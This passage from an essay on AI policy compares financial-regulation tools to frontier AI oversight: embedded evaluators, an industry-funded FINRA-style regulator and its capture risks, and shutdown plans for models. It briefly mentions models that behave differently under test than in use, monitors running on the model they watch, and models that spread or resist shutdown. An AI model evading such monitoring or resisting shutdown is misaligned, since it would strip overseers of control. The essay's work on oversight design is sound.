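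Some people want the same for AI, which they call dedicated continuous supervision. It is expensive, so it makes sense only where failures are very damaging and there are few companies to watch. AI fits both conditions, since perhaps three to six American companies work at the frontier. Peter Wills, who has argued for this approach, would let supervisors delay, change or reverse a model's deployment.

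Embedded supervision needs less measurement than a capital rule, because a supervisor can investigate a worrying decision before anyone has agreed on a metric. It also covers models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the hacking of Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to do this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

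Anthropic has started a voluntary version. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's and would publish their risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people are involved and Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings. METR has already publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how much its models speed up research, which is a good sign, but METR can't order the company to do anything.

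Evaluators also need funding. Anthropic says they should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. It has also recruited the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps customers adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that nobody has settled how to fund evaluators or what they should see and report.

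Amodei wants a law requiring embedded evaluators. A coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) goes further and asks the Senate to have the government set binding standards, because companies decide how much voluntary access to give.

### An industry-funded regulator

The main rival proposal is to copy FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. It is a private body that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Every firm has to join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or ban them, and industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget. The SEC can overrule it, and members can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts.

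Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that an industry body like FINRA would stop AI companies from losing customers to rivals when they spend longer on safety tests, because all of them would have to run the same tests. Minor rule changes at FINRA take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them, so a similar body for AI could update its tests far faster than Congress could. It could also pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress would be unlikely to allow for civil servants.

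The obvious objection is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. In 1994, for example, researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding prices that ended in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at their customers' expense. FINRA's predecessor, which was responsible for policing the dealers, belonged to the industry. The SEC later made it give the public more seats on its board.

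Capture could be worse in AI because the regulator would have only about a dozen member companies, each rich and influential. In April Thomas proposed giving every company a seat on the board and charging them fees. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), published three months later, has better defences against capture. Independent board members would outnumber those from industry, and companies would elect their representatives jointly. A levy on computing providers would fund the regulator, so that no single developer could threaten its budget. The government agency could write a rule itself if the regulator failed to produce one. Thomas also wants the regulator to test models that companies use only internally.

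Government supervisors are open to capture as well. IndyMac, a California savings bank, was close to failure in May 2008 when its federal regulator let it count $18 million it had just received as if the money had arrived by the end of March. This kept the bank's official capital rating above the level that would have triggered restrictions. IndyMac failed in July and cost the insurance fund more than $10 billion. The regulator was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised, which could switch to a different regulator. Congress abolished the agency in 2010.

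Close daily contact can also make supervisors sympathetic to the people they supervise, and outsiders may not notice this because much of the work is confidential. Bank regulators have tried moving supervisors to a different bank every few years, making them wait before taking a job in the industry, and examining the same issue at several banks at once. AI regulators could adopt all three measures.

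The two proposals could work together, but they would help with different problems. An industry body is good at writing and updating common rules, including tests that a model must pass. Those tests are only as good as the available measurements. Supervisors can use their judgement where measurements are poor, though outsiders would find that judgement harder to check. Until alignment can be measured well, giving supervisors access seems more urgent than setting new pass marks. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can be part of AI regulation but can't replace public oversight.

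The US government has not adopted either model. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an industry-backed regulator. Google DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, had called for one that month, according to Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. By August a draft executive order had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached a vote of the full House, including one that would require outside audits.

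### Plans for shutting down

Since 2008 large banks have had to write resolution plans, also called living wills, which explain how the authorities could close them without a wider crisis. A plan lists the bank's legal entities, the services that other firms depend on, and the staff and computer systems that must keep running. American regulators can reject these plans, and in 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight most important banks. Banks have simplified their structures as a result.

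Resolution plans have had few real tests. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan ready but instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS. Barnard counts this as a success for the reforms, because shareholders and some bondholders took heavy losses and the trouble did not spread far. That is partly fair, but the government also guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's possible losses. UBS gave up the guarantee that August without using it. The episode is better evidence for making investors bear losses than for resolution plans, because the authorities chose not to follow theirs.

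Mehta proposes similar plans for retiring or shutting down AI models. A useful plan would record where every copy runs, who has the authority to stop it, which customers depend on it and which older model could replace it. A company could rehearse the plan during normal operations and measure how long it takes. Writing the plan might also reveal a problematic dependency, such as a security monitor that runs on the same model it is supposed to watch. The plan would work only for copies the company controls.

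| Safeguard | How far AI could use it | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting incidents to a coordinator | Usable now | People can report the failures they notice, though a duty to report needs a law |
| Continuous supervision | Usable now | There are few companies, and supervisors can work without an agreed metric |
| Drills that test a company's precautions | Usable now | Examiners can time detection and shutdown |
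| Shutdown plans for models on a company's own computers | Usable now | The company can list the copies and rehearse |
| Industry-funded regulator | Usable now for inspecting procedures, once Congress creates it | Its pass marks for models would need better tests |
| Stress tests of a model's behaviour | Usable if a measurement problem is solved | Testers need to know that behaviour in tests matches behaviour in use |
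| Requirements based on compute at risk | Usable if a measurement problem is solved | Autonomy and reach need fixed scales that companies can't easily manipulate |
| Buffers that grow in booms | Usable if a measurement problem is solved | Regulators need a reliable sign that capabilities are surging |
| Capital that absorbs any loss | Depends on features AI lacks | An alignment score holds nothing in reserve |
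| A public backstop for those that fail a test | Depends on features AI lacks | Governments can supply money but not alignment |
| Resolution of a model that has spread or resists | Depends on features AI lacks | The authorities need control of every copy |
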